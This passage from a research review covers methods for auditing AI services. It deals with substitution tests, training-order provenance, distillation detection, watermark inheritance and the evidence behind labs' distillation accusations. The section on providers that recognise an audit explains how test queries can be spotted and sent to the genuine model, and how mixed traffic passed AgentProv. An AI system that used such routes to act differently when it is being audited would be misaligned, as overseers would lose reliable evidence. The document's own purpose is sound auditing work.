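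Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, make the permitted settings part of the claim under test. Their subject is coding agents, models that read, edit and run software, and whose providers control many of the settings. The auditor lists six to nine permitted configurations, runs the genuine model in each, and computes a separate p-value for each. The accusation stands only if the service fails against all of them:

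accuse if the largest p-value is at or below 5%

Suppose the p-value is 0.001 against the default configuration but 0.30 against the same model with reasoning switched off. The auditor makes no accusation, because the provider could be serving the model it claims with reasoning switched off. A single configuration must explain all the evidence, so the provider cannot use one to explain the service's pattern of edits and another to explain its answers to factual questions.

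On services that honestly ran Qwen3.5-27B, CertClaim's evidence produced false accusations in 68.6% of audits when Lu and colleagues compared the services only with the default configuration, and in 1.4% when they allowed all nine configurations. On seven other models, the rate with all configurations was between 0% and 7.1%. Quadrupling the amount of evidence raised the false positive rate of the default-only comparison from 23.7% to 37.0%, averaged over six setups with open-weight models. Statistical theory predicts this increase, because the honest service really does differ from the default and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect.

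Lu and colleagues also challenge the low error rates reported for earlier tests. KBF wrongly flagged a service running Qwen3.5-27B in its standard reasoning mode in 67.5% of audits. Fang and colleagues had reported no false accusations in 30 trials with changed settings, but those trials changed only role prompts, temperature and retrieved documents. AgentProv did even worse, wrongly flagging 20% of services even in the default configuration and exceeding the permitted false positive rate in all 18 of Lu and colleagues' experimental settings. Lu and colleagues had to rebuild AgentProv from its description, so their version may account for some of the gap. AgentProv's original system-prompt trials also used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and varied only the system prompt.

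CertClaim itself passed in all 18 settings, under a lenient rule that failed a method only if the data clearly showed a false positive rate above 5%. Its mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence, but it covers only the listed configurations. The guarantee doesn't protect an honest provider that uses an unlisted one, and a list that is too broad could let a cheap copy pass. Some copies are hard to detect even with a reasonable list. Three modified versions of Qwen3.5-27B, including a 4-bit one, behaved more like the default model than some permitted configurations did. CertClaim caught these three by adding questions whose answers depend more directly on the weights, but it missed some mixtures of the coding model Devstral with its predecessor.

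An auditor can conclude little from a rejection without a list of the settings the test allowed for. A provider could supply that list before the audit, which would also make it harder to explain a failure afterward by inventing an innocent setting.

### Providers that recognise an audit

A dishonest provider can send suspected test questions to the genuine model and all other questions to a cheaper one. Suppose it substitutes the cheaper model on 30% of ordinary requests, but recognises 90% of audit requests and sends those to the genuine model. Only 3% of the auditor's answers would then come from the cheaper model. When 5% of requests were substituted, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the substitute, so a 3% rate would often escape detection.

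A provider can easily recognise some tests, because few customers send an API the letter "x" and ask for one token, or ask for a random colour 50 times. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference model and can have another model reword them, but they state that KBF offers no security against a provider that recognises every question. Zhu and colleagues use real users' prompts and send each one once, but they did not test their method against a provider that knows how the audit works.

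Wang and colleagues tried several ways to cheat AgentProv. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy a larger model's tool choices on 48 tasks. It passed the audit on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, with a p-value of 0.013. Instructing a cheap model to imitate an expensive one did not work at all. But the audit accepted a service as GPT-4o when GPT-4o mini answered half the requests and GPT-4o answered the rest. A provider that could recognise each task and replay the genuine model's pattern of choices would be undetectable on those tasks, so Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and replacing them often.

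An auditor could keep the provider from recognising an audit by collecting prompts and answers from customers who agreed to share them, instead of sending test questions. API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt, so it could in principle score these records if the auditor had the advertised model's weights and calibrated the test on similar prompts. For closed models, this would require the developer's help. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running, also requires cooperation.

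### Tracing a model to its parent

A company can also download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and release the result as its own. Tests for substitution are little help here because they react to almost any change. Gao and colleagues could often detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps. Slight fine-tuning can also break the signatures in a model's final layer, so an investigator needs a trace that survives further training.

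One such trace is the order in which the original developer presented the training texts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped and written over but still shows faint marks of the old writing. Language models tend to remember texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuning, like the overwriting, does not fully erase this pattern.

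Suppose a developer shuffled five texts before training and recorded the order. An investigator measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text. If the probabilities rise exactly in the recorded order, the p-value is 1/120, because the shuffle made all 120 possible orders equally likely. As with the rank lemma for random strings, this holds no matter how the suspect was trained or how easy some of the texts are.

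Real models show a much fainter pattern, so the investigator computes the correlation between position and log-probability over many texts. For an unrelated model, this correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n texts. If the true correlation were 0.02, the investigator would need roughly 79,000 texts to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸. Some texts are harder to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities can reduce this noise while keeping the p-value valid.

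Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Using the probabilities these models assigned to the training texts, they got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or smaller in all but six cases. They also developed two methods that need only text from the suspect model. One looks for overlaps between that text and the training data, and requires several hundred thousand tokens. The other needs only a few hundred tokens, but the investigator must repeat the last part of the original training, for example the final 1%, with the data in new orders. The investigator then checks which version best predicts the suspect's text.

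All of these methods require the original developer's data and the order in which it was used. For a fully open model, anyone may be able to get both. For other models, only the developer can bring the case, and a court would want proof that the developer finalized its record of that order before examining the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose an order that matched the suspect model's probabilities.

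A small p-value shows that the suspect model depends in some way on that training run or its data order. It does not show that someone copied the weights, because a model trained on the original's outputs might also inherit a trace of the order. It also can't always identify the parent model. Pythia's developers, for example, trained models of different sizes on the same data in the same order, so a correlation with that order could come from any of them.

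Auditors can look for shared lineage between models without training records by comparing the models' mistakes. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates model size from obscure facts, also compares models' wrong answers using a hallucination-similarity score. Two unrelated models can both know the capital of Norway, but if both give the same wrong founding date for dozens of small towns, they plausibly share an origin. Suppose that two models are both wrong on 200 questions and that unrelated models choose the same wrong answer 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 10 matches, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 40 matches would be very strong evidence of some connection.

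That calculation depends on the 5% figure, which no random shuffle guarantees. The investigator has to estimate it from models believed to be unrelated, which may still have learned the same error from the same web page. The questions also have to be rare enough that other models seldom give the same answers. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, other models matched 44% to 79% of the reference model's answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, although many of those answers were presumably correct.

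Fingerprinting methods that are poor at detecting modified copies may still be useful for tracing which model a copy came from. Lu and colleagues object that such methods can match a derivative most closely to its source model. That is a defect when checking whether a provider served the exact advertised model, but it is the result an investigator needs when tracing a model's lineage.

Models can also behave alike because they were trained on similar data, even if their weights come from different parents. In AgentProv's comparisons, three Hermes models had similar fine-tuning but different parents, and each chose tools more like its own parent than like the other Hermes models. But the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training several existing models on outputs from its R1 model, resembled one another regardless of their parents. Similar tool choices or shared rare errors are therefore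 reason to suspect a connection between two models, but they cannot alone show whether one developer copied the other's weights or trained on the other model's answers.

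## Can outputs show that one model was trained on another's answers?

In distillation, the student model learns to predict the teacher model's saved answers token by token. It learns to match everything in them, including habits unrelated to the skill the developer wants, and auditors look for these habits.

### What a student inherits

A student can pick up the words the teacher uses most often, its use of headings and bullet points, and the way it sets out its reasoning, such as checking each step before going on. The student may also learn mistakes the teacher often makes, and it may refuse the same requests in the same words.

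Some of a model's habits are too slight for a reader to notice. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols. They fine-tuned four small models on o1's answers, then replaced the unusual characters in other o1 answers with plain codes. This raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.057 to 0.073 more in the fine-tuned models than in the same models before fine-tuning. In nine control models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, the same measure was at most 0.037. The highest control result, from Google's Gemma 3 12B, is close enough to the fine-tuned models' range to be a concern, and the researchers treat the measure as a cue rather than standalone evidence.

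A student model occasionally gives the teacher's name as its own, because the name appeared in some of the teacher's answers it was trained on. But a developer can delete the name before training, and answers to maths or coding questions rarely mention it. *Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses adversarial prompts to make a model reveal its teacher's identity. The method scored 0% on students of DeepSeek-R1.

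### Why resemblance is weak evidence

A model can also give another model's name as its own even if it wasn't distilled from that model. People have posted many chatbot conversations online, so a model trained on web pages may learn that AI assistants introduce themselves as ChatGPT. The web also contains articles, code and homework answers written by models, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model.

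Two models may also resemble each other because both learned from a third. If two developers train on the same public collection of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, their models may sound alike although neither developer copied the other. Rawat and colleagues found the ancestry of modern models so entangled that clean test cases were hard to find. For some tests they paired models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. They also used Alibaba's Qwen models, though they acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for those.

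A difference in style also does not show that two models had different training data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) asked several models to continue the openings of web pages, then trained a classifier to identify which model had written each passage.

| Models compared | Classifier accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Six public models, different data | 85.0% | 16.7% |
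| Three sizes, same data | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Three learning rates, same data and size | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Three random seeds, all else the same | 46.1% | 33.3% |

The random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The classifier's 46.1% accuracy is for single passages. If the wrong guesses split evenly between the other two models, the most common label over 100 passages would be right about 98% of the time. A developer accused of distillation therefore can't clear itself by showing that a classifier can tell its model from the alleged teacher.

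### Comparing a model with its earlier version

As in membership inference, the suspect's low loss on a teacher's answers may only mean that the answers are easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore measure how much lower the suspect's loss is than that of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the suspect. Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 1.40 on candidate teacher A's answers and 1.00 on candidate B's, while the suspect has losses of 1.10 and 0.95. The suspect's loss is lower on B's answers, but it improved more on A's (by 0.30, against 0.05 for B), so A is more likely to be the teacher.

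The researchers tested this on 19 small models, each trained on the answers of one of three teacher models, choosing among four candidate teachers for each. Choosing the candidate with the largest improvement was right for all 19 students, while choosing the one with the lowest loss was wrong for every student of two of the teachers. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

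The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹²¹, are evidence only against the null hypothesis that the true teacher ranks first no more often than a random choice would. Any systematic preference would lead the test to reject this hypothesis, including one that a model acquired from a third teacher with a similar style.

It is harder to tell whether the teacher is on the list at all. To decide this, the researchers required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin, which they set using other students whose teachers they knew. They then removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the true teacher, but it did in 5 of 19 cases when they had used only students of other teachers. An auditor investigating a closed teacher may not have any confirmed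 students of it to set the margin with.

The method also needs the suspect's logits and, above all, the teacher's reasoning. It picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models that had learned from R1's outputs, but for none of them when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers. Closed reasoning models often show customers only an answer or a summary of the reasoning. Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown, such as QwQ-32B, but they call those results preliminary.

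### Shadow models

An auditor who has no earlier version can build the comparison models instead. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) adapts LiRA, the membership test that compares a suspect with models trained with and without a text. The suspects were fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 500 questions with its reasoning written out. For comparison, Chen and Du trained 50 "distilled" shadow models on that reasoning and 50 "independent" ones on the questions' reference answers, each on a random half of the questions.

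For each question, Chen and Du measure the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of the teacher's reasoning, and turn it into a likelihood ratio as LiRA does. One question gives weak evidence (a test based on single questions had an AUC of 0.67), so they add up the logarithms of all 500 ratios and rank the suspect's total among those of the 50 independent shadows. If the suspect's total is the highest, the p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one.

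This result is promising but very narrow. All the main results come from one teacher, one base model and one training recipe, and Chen and Du do not say how many separate suspects they tested. Even with no false alarms among fifty innocent models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%. The p-value can't fall below 0.02 without more shadow models, and reaching 0.001 would take 999 independent ones.

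The null hypothesis is also narrow, because it covers a developer who trained on the reference answers but not one who used a third model's reasoning or a public dataset that happened to include the teacher's. Another model's reasoning could easily resemble the teacher's more than the reference answers do, which would make an innocent developer look guilty. The auditor could add shadows trained on other models' reasoning, but would have to guess which models the developer used.

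In a smaller experiment with 20 shadows of each kind, the suspects' totals fell when their developer trained on paraphrased reasoning, and fell further when a different model did the paraphrasing. The test still flagged every suspect at the 5% level. Chen and Du did not test the effect of further training on clean data.

This test would be hard to run on a frontier model because the auditor would have to fine-tune dozens of copies of the suspect's base model, which a closed developer does not release. The test also assumes that the audit questions were in the student's training data. Chen and Du suggest taking the questions from the teacher's API logs, which works only if the teacher's owner can tell which customer was collecting answers.

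### Reading expert routing through proxies

Li and colleagues look for a different kind of trace to try to avoid training a large model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router chooses which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. They suggest that a student model inherits some of its teacher's routing patterns.

An outsider cannot see the routing inside a closed model, so Li and colleagues train a proxy, an open mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, to imitate the closed model's answers to 280 prompts. They do this for the teacher and, if necessary, for each suspect. They then compare which experts the proxies use for different subjects and which they tend to use together.

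The researchers trained a pair of small student models on each of nine datasets. One student in each pair was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the test had to identify which one. It was right for eight of the nine pairs when the researchers could read the students' routing directly. (The published figure is 94% because it averages four subject groups of unequal size.) When they used proxies for the students too, it was right for all nine. A simpler method that classifies writing style was right for seven.

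Nine forced choices are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The test also has no null hypothesis that neither model was distilled, because it must always pick one of the pair. The undistilled students had no training signal from R1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would flag a model whose training data included R1's text from the web.

The proxies learn only from text, so differences between their routing patterns must come from differences between the answers. The perfect score therefore does not show that the students inherited R1's internal routing. Fine-tuning a proxy may just be a sensitive way to compare styles. It does keep compute low, since a larger suspected model does not require a larger proxy. But an auditor of a frontier model would not have an otherwise identical, undistilled version to compare it with.

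### Watermarking the teacher's answers

A developer can make its models' answers easier to trace by watermarking them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark that the company is adding to its models. When several next words would do equally well, the watermark replaces the random numbers that normally decide between them with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers cannot see the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it.

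Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. A match shows only that Claude was probably involved in writing a text. The watermark is sparse in code and factual passages, where the model has few choices. It may also be unreliable on some older Claude models if a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting, according to an Anthropic support page.

A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked answers can inherit the watermark. In 2024, Sander and colleagues found that such students produce more of the tokens that the watermark's key selects, an effect they called radioactivity. Their test counts those tokens in the student's text, but only where the student repeats short word sequences from the teacher's text.

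In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) look for a broader trace. They run the suspect's answers through a small open model and calculate how that model's weights would have to change to make the answers more likely. They do the same for answers that the teacher generated under its real key and under each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the kinds of change that ordinary models' answers also produce, they rank the 1,000 keys by how well each matches the suspect. As with random strings hidden in web pages, if the suspect's answers contain no information about the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

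Chang and colleagues tested this on students built from 24 base models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. Each student learned from about 1,900 solutions to maths problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Each version of the watermark had 1,200 students. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students that Chang and colleagues' test missed were weak ones that had failed to learn the maths. Students built from Qwen3-8B-Base were an exception. They solved 87% of a set of arithmetic word problems, but the test detected only 24% of these students with the three-token watermark.

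The null hypothesis is much broader than in the shadow-model test. It covers every model whose answers carry no information about the key, whatever else its developer did, so shared data or a third teacher unconnected to the key cannot raise the false positive rate. But this guarantee is an average over random keys. A company that uses one key for years might have drawn one that happens to match many innocent models, and it would then repeat the same false accusation in audit after audit. It could check for this by testing the key on models that predate the watermark. Most of these experiments used the TextSeal watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a test on a million Wikipedia passages, but that test checks for false alarms about texts rather than about models.

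The null hypothesis does not cover indirect exposure, such as when a developer trains on watermarked answers that somebody else posted or on the outputs of another student model. A small amount of such text would probably not lead to an accusation. With the three-token watermark, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the mark, and it exceeded 90% only when at least 75% did. A developer could therefore make detection less likely by diluting the teacher's answers with unmarked text.

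The auditor also has to guess what the student learned from the teacher. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected all the students with the one-token watermark when it used maths problems like those in their training data. It detected only 5% of the same students with programming problems and 1% with ordinary chat.

The next table shows the share of students detected, at a 5% false positive rate, when their developer rewrote the answers before training or trained them further on clean data. At that rate, a figure near 5% is no better than chance.

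| Developer's action | One-token watermark | Three-token watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mild paraphrasing | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate paraphrasing | 33% | 5% |
| Aggressive paraphrasing | 13% | 0% |
| Further fine-tuning on maths in eight languages | 33% | 21% |
| Further fine-tuning on code and science | 3% | 6% |
| Further reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% |

Students trained on paraphrased answers did better at arithmetic, solving more than 77% of the problems, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the originals. The fine-tuning on only 1,900 code and science examples slightly improved the students' arithmetic but lowered their scores on another maths test, Math-500, by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. After that fine-tuning, the older token-counting test did better than the new one on the one-token watermark, detecting 39% of students. A test that uses the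 students' weights and their original training examples still detected at least 92% at the same false positive rate, but an outside auditor is unlikely to have either.

This method would be easier than shadow models to use on a frontier model. The teacher's owner must generate answers to 512 prompts under each of 1,000 keys, but can reuse them for other suspects. Each audit needs only about a million tokens from the suspect. Nobody has shown that the trace survives in a model hundreds of times larger whose developer kept training it on other data for months.

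### Invented experts in fine-tuned models

Models also leave unplanned marks in the text they write. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents written by Claude Sonnet, which contained false facts about five unrelated topics. A fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the fine-tuned models' text, as a cake-baking researcher, the chair of a drug-approval committee, a chief technology officer, a political researcher and an archaeological chemist. Claude had reused her name across topics, and the models had learned to mention her when they learned the false facts.

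To bring out such details, the researchers start with an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". They then choose each token by exaggerating the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base:

score = (1 + β) log p(fine-tuned) − β log p(base)

Suppose β is 1 and fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.3% to 3%. The token's relative weight is then 0.03² / 0.003, or 0.3. A second token, with a probability of 20% in both models, gets a weight of 0.2. The first token is now more likely to be chosen, although the fine-tuned model by itself would choose it far less often than the second.

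How often a quirk appears in a model's outputs is a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data. The name "Dr. Rodriguez" appeared in 56% of the training documents about drug approval and in 48% of the texts recovered from the models trained on them. For cake baking, the figures were 0.5% and 49%.

This method requires the full next-token probabilities of both the fine-tuned model and its base, not just the top 20. An auditor could use the method on a company's modified copy of an open-weight model if the company released the copy, but not on a closed model.

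A recurring name can suggest which model wrote the training text, and perhaps which version. When Brzozowski and colleagues queried Claude Opus 4 directly, it produced Elena Rodriguez 17% of the time and a successor, Elena Vasquez, 30% of the time. But a name cannot show how the developer got the text, because characters invented by models have spread across the web. Some are listed as authors on 1,655 records in the research archive Zenodo.

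### Hidden traits between related models

A student model may pick up some of its teacher's traits even if the developer deletes every telltale name and phrase from the teacher's answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. A student trained on the numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Plausibly, the weights that encode the preference also slightly affect which numbers the model picks, so a student that learns to match the numbers also acquires some of the preference.

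In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile in open-weight models. They used LoRA fine-tuning, where a setting called the rank controls the number of added weights. An unmodified Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights. It nearly disappeared when they left out the system prompt that the student had seen in training, with the rate falling from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

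Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

Subliminal learning is therefore evidence that filtering out suspicious words cannot guarantee clean training data, but it is a poor basis for a distillation test. The owner of a teacher model could plant a harmless preference and look for it in a suspected student model. But a student built on a different base model would probably not inherit the preference, and even one built on the same base might show it only under a particular prompt.

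## What evidence have labs offered when they accuse others of distillation?

The owner of a teacher model has logs that an outside auditor lacks, which record what each account asked, when, from which network address, and how the customer paid. American developers have relied heavily on such records when accusing Chinese developers of training on the American models' answers.

These accusations usually claim that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, that a particular lab was responsible, and that the lab trained a released model on the answers. The provider's logs support the first claim best and the third least, because the training happens on the accused lab's computers. Suppose a provider is 99% sure that someone collected the answers, 90% sure that it has named the right lab if so, and 70% sure that the lab trained a released model on them if the first two claims are true. The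 chance that all three claims are true is then 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 62%.

### OpenAI's allegations about DeepSeek

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work.

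A Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes some of the memo's evidence. OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" find ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

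If OpenAI is right, the accounts support the first two claims. The code suggests that employees intended to train on the answers, but does not show that any released model learned from them. In the quoted passages, OpenAI also does not explain how it connected the accounts to employees or learned about the code. OpenAI released the memo publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank brief. Readers can therefore see the allegations but would need OpenAI's account records to verify them.

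DeepSeek's own publications could be better evidence for the third claim. In written testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. But "external data" could include many things besides answers collected directly from a rival's model, such as web pages that happened to contain such answers.

### Anthropic's account records

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running campaigns against Claude. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. Google had also reported an attack that month, of only 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

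Anthropic's statement describes its evidence in much more detail than the quoted parts of OpenAI's memo do. The table separates evidence about who was responsible from evidence about what they wanted. "Metadata" means information about a request other than its text.

| Lab | Exchanges | Evidence that the lab was responsible | Evidence of its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that Anthropic traced to specific researchers | Prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers |
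| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles | Attempts to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and "infrastructure indicators" | Timing that matched its public product plans, and a rapid switch to a new Claude model |

Anthropic cites patterns in prompts as evidence that someone was collecting Claude's answers in bulk. One example prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. Anthropic says it saw variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability. A company that sells a data-analysis tool might innocently send one such prompt thousands of times, but it would have little reason to spread its requests over so many accounts.

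Identifying the lab behind the accounts is harder. DeepSeek's alleged accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, which suggests that one operator controlled them but doesn't show who it was. A network address may lead only to a relay, which Anthropic calls a proxy service. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, and it says that labs there use these services to get around the restriction. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

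The metadata is therefore crucial, but Anthropic does not say what it contained. An employee's username in a file path would be strong evidence, while a matching city and job title would be weak. Even a correctly identified employee might have been using Claude to write ordinary software, although that is a poor explanation for millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions and that, in some cases, industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

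The MiniMax case comes closest to supporting the third claim. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab collecting training data would want answers from the best model available, but so would a lab comparing its unfinished model with competitors or using Claude to write software before a launch.

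Anthropic says it published the statement to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The statement contains no logs, account records or tests of the accused models' outputs, and its example prompt is an approximation. But Anthropic shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of its account.

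### The Alibaba letter and the September report

In April 2026 the US government made a similar accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

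In a letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters saw the letter. The counts are evidence of heavy use, but they don't show how Anthropic identified Qwen. Alibaba also sells cloud services to other companies, so an investigator would have to rule out its customers before blaming its AI lab.

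In September the alleged number of exchanges rose to 151 million, a figure in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. This may be consistent with the June letter, because Anthropic's 10 September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers a much longer period than the letter did. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

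Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News. The summary mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that software uses to identify a customer. It also says some labs bought transcripts of Claude conversations from resellers. A lab that did this could train on Claude's answers without querying Claude, and Anthropic's logs would then show queries from the reseller or its customers.

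ClawBeat also describes attackers who silently rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude. This would complicate any test of the accused service's outputs, because the rerouted answers would resemble Claude's whether or not the lab had trained a model on Claude's outputs. If the lab had released the accused model's weights, an investigator could avoid this problem by running the model directly.

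### The US agencies' advisory

Two days before Anthropic's threat report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI stated the third claim much more directly. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). It says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

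The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot give the American models each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted, but not how the agencies know. The agencies might have an informant inside a lab or intercepted messages, either of which could be far better evidence of training than a provider's logs. But they might be relying mainly on what American companies told them, in which case the advisory would add little independent support to those companies' accusations.

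At least one detail in the advisory appears to be wrong. The advisory says that DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither existed during the stated period, so neither could have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. The error is a good reason to ask for the underlying records, though it does not show that the accusation is false.

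Not every model on the lists suggests wrongdoing either. Moonshot's list includes the open-weight GPT-oss-20b, so Moonshot could have collected that model's answers without evading OpenAI's access restrictions.

The advisory also describes MiniMax using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software. This use might break Anthropic's terms, but it would not by itself be distillation, and it could explain some of the traffic before MiniMax's launch.

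### Did the answers train a released model?

No published independent test appears to have confirmed that any accused lab trained a released model on answers from these campaigns. The closest is probably the reference-based test by Rawat and colleagues, who applied it to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and called the results preliminary.

Anthropic could run a stronger test than an outsider, because that method depends on the teacher's reasoning and Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning. It could also generate answers to the prompts in its logs and measure whether Kimi K3 predicts them unusually well, using the same comparisons with an earlier model and other possible teachers.

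A negative result would not clear Moonshot or any other lab. DeepSeek's alleged prompts included requests for Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way might learn to produce answers that Claude would grade highly without imitating Claude's writing. Anthropic also says that some distillers use Claude to generate tasks rather than answers. A test for Claude's habits in the student's text could easily miss both uses of Claude.

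A provider could connect its logs to a released model by watermarking the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. Suppose it chose one of 1,000 watermark keys at random for each group of accounts. If a lab's next model matched one group's key better than the other 999 keys, the p-value would be 0.001. This would be strong evidence that text from those accounts had reached the model, though the lab might have bought that text from a reseller.

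### How much distillation contributed

Even if all three claims are true, the accused model might have been nearly as good without the collected answers. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI development and infer this partly from its "sheer scale", which they put at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. But scale alone is weak evidence of how much distillation contributed. A few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the trillions often used to train large models, yet a small set of good examples late in training can change a model considerably.

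*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes an experiment that Anthropic published. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% when trained on only summaries of the reasoning. The 8.6-point difference is evidence that the full reasoning is valuable to a distiller. However, the experiment did not involve any accused lab's model, and the article does not give the student's score before training, which is needed to estimate the total benefit.

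Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the September disclosures do not measure how widespread distillation is in China.

### Replies and criticism

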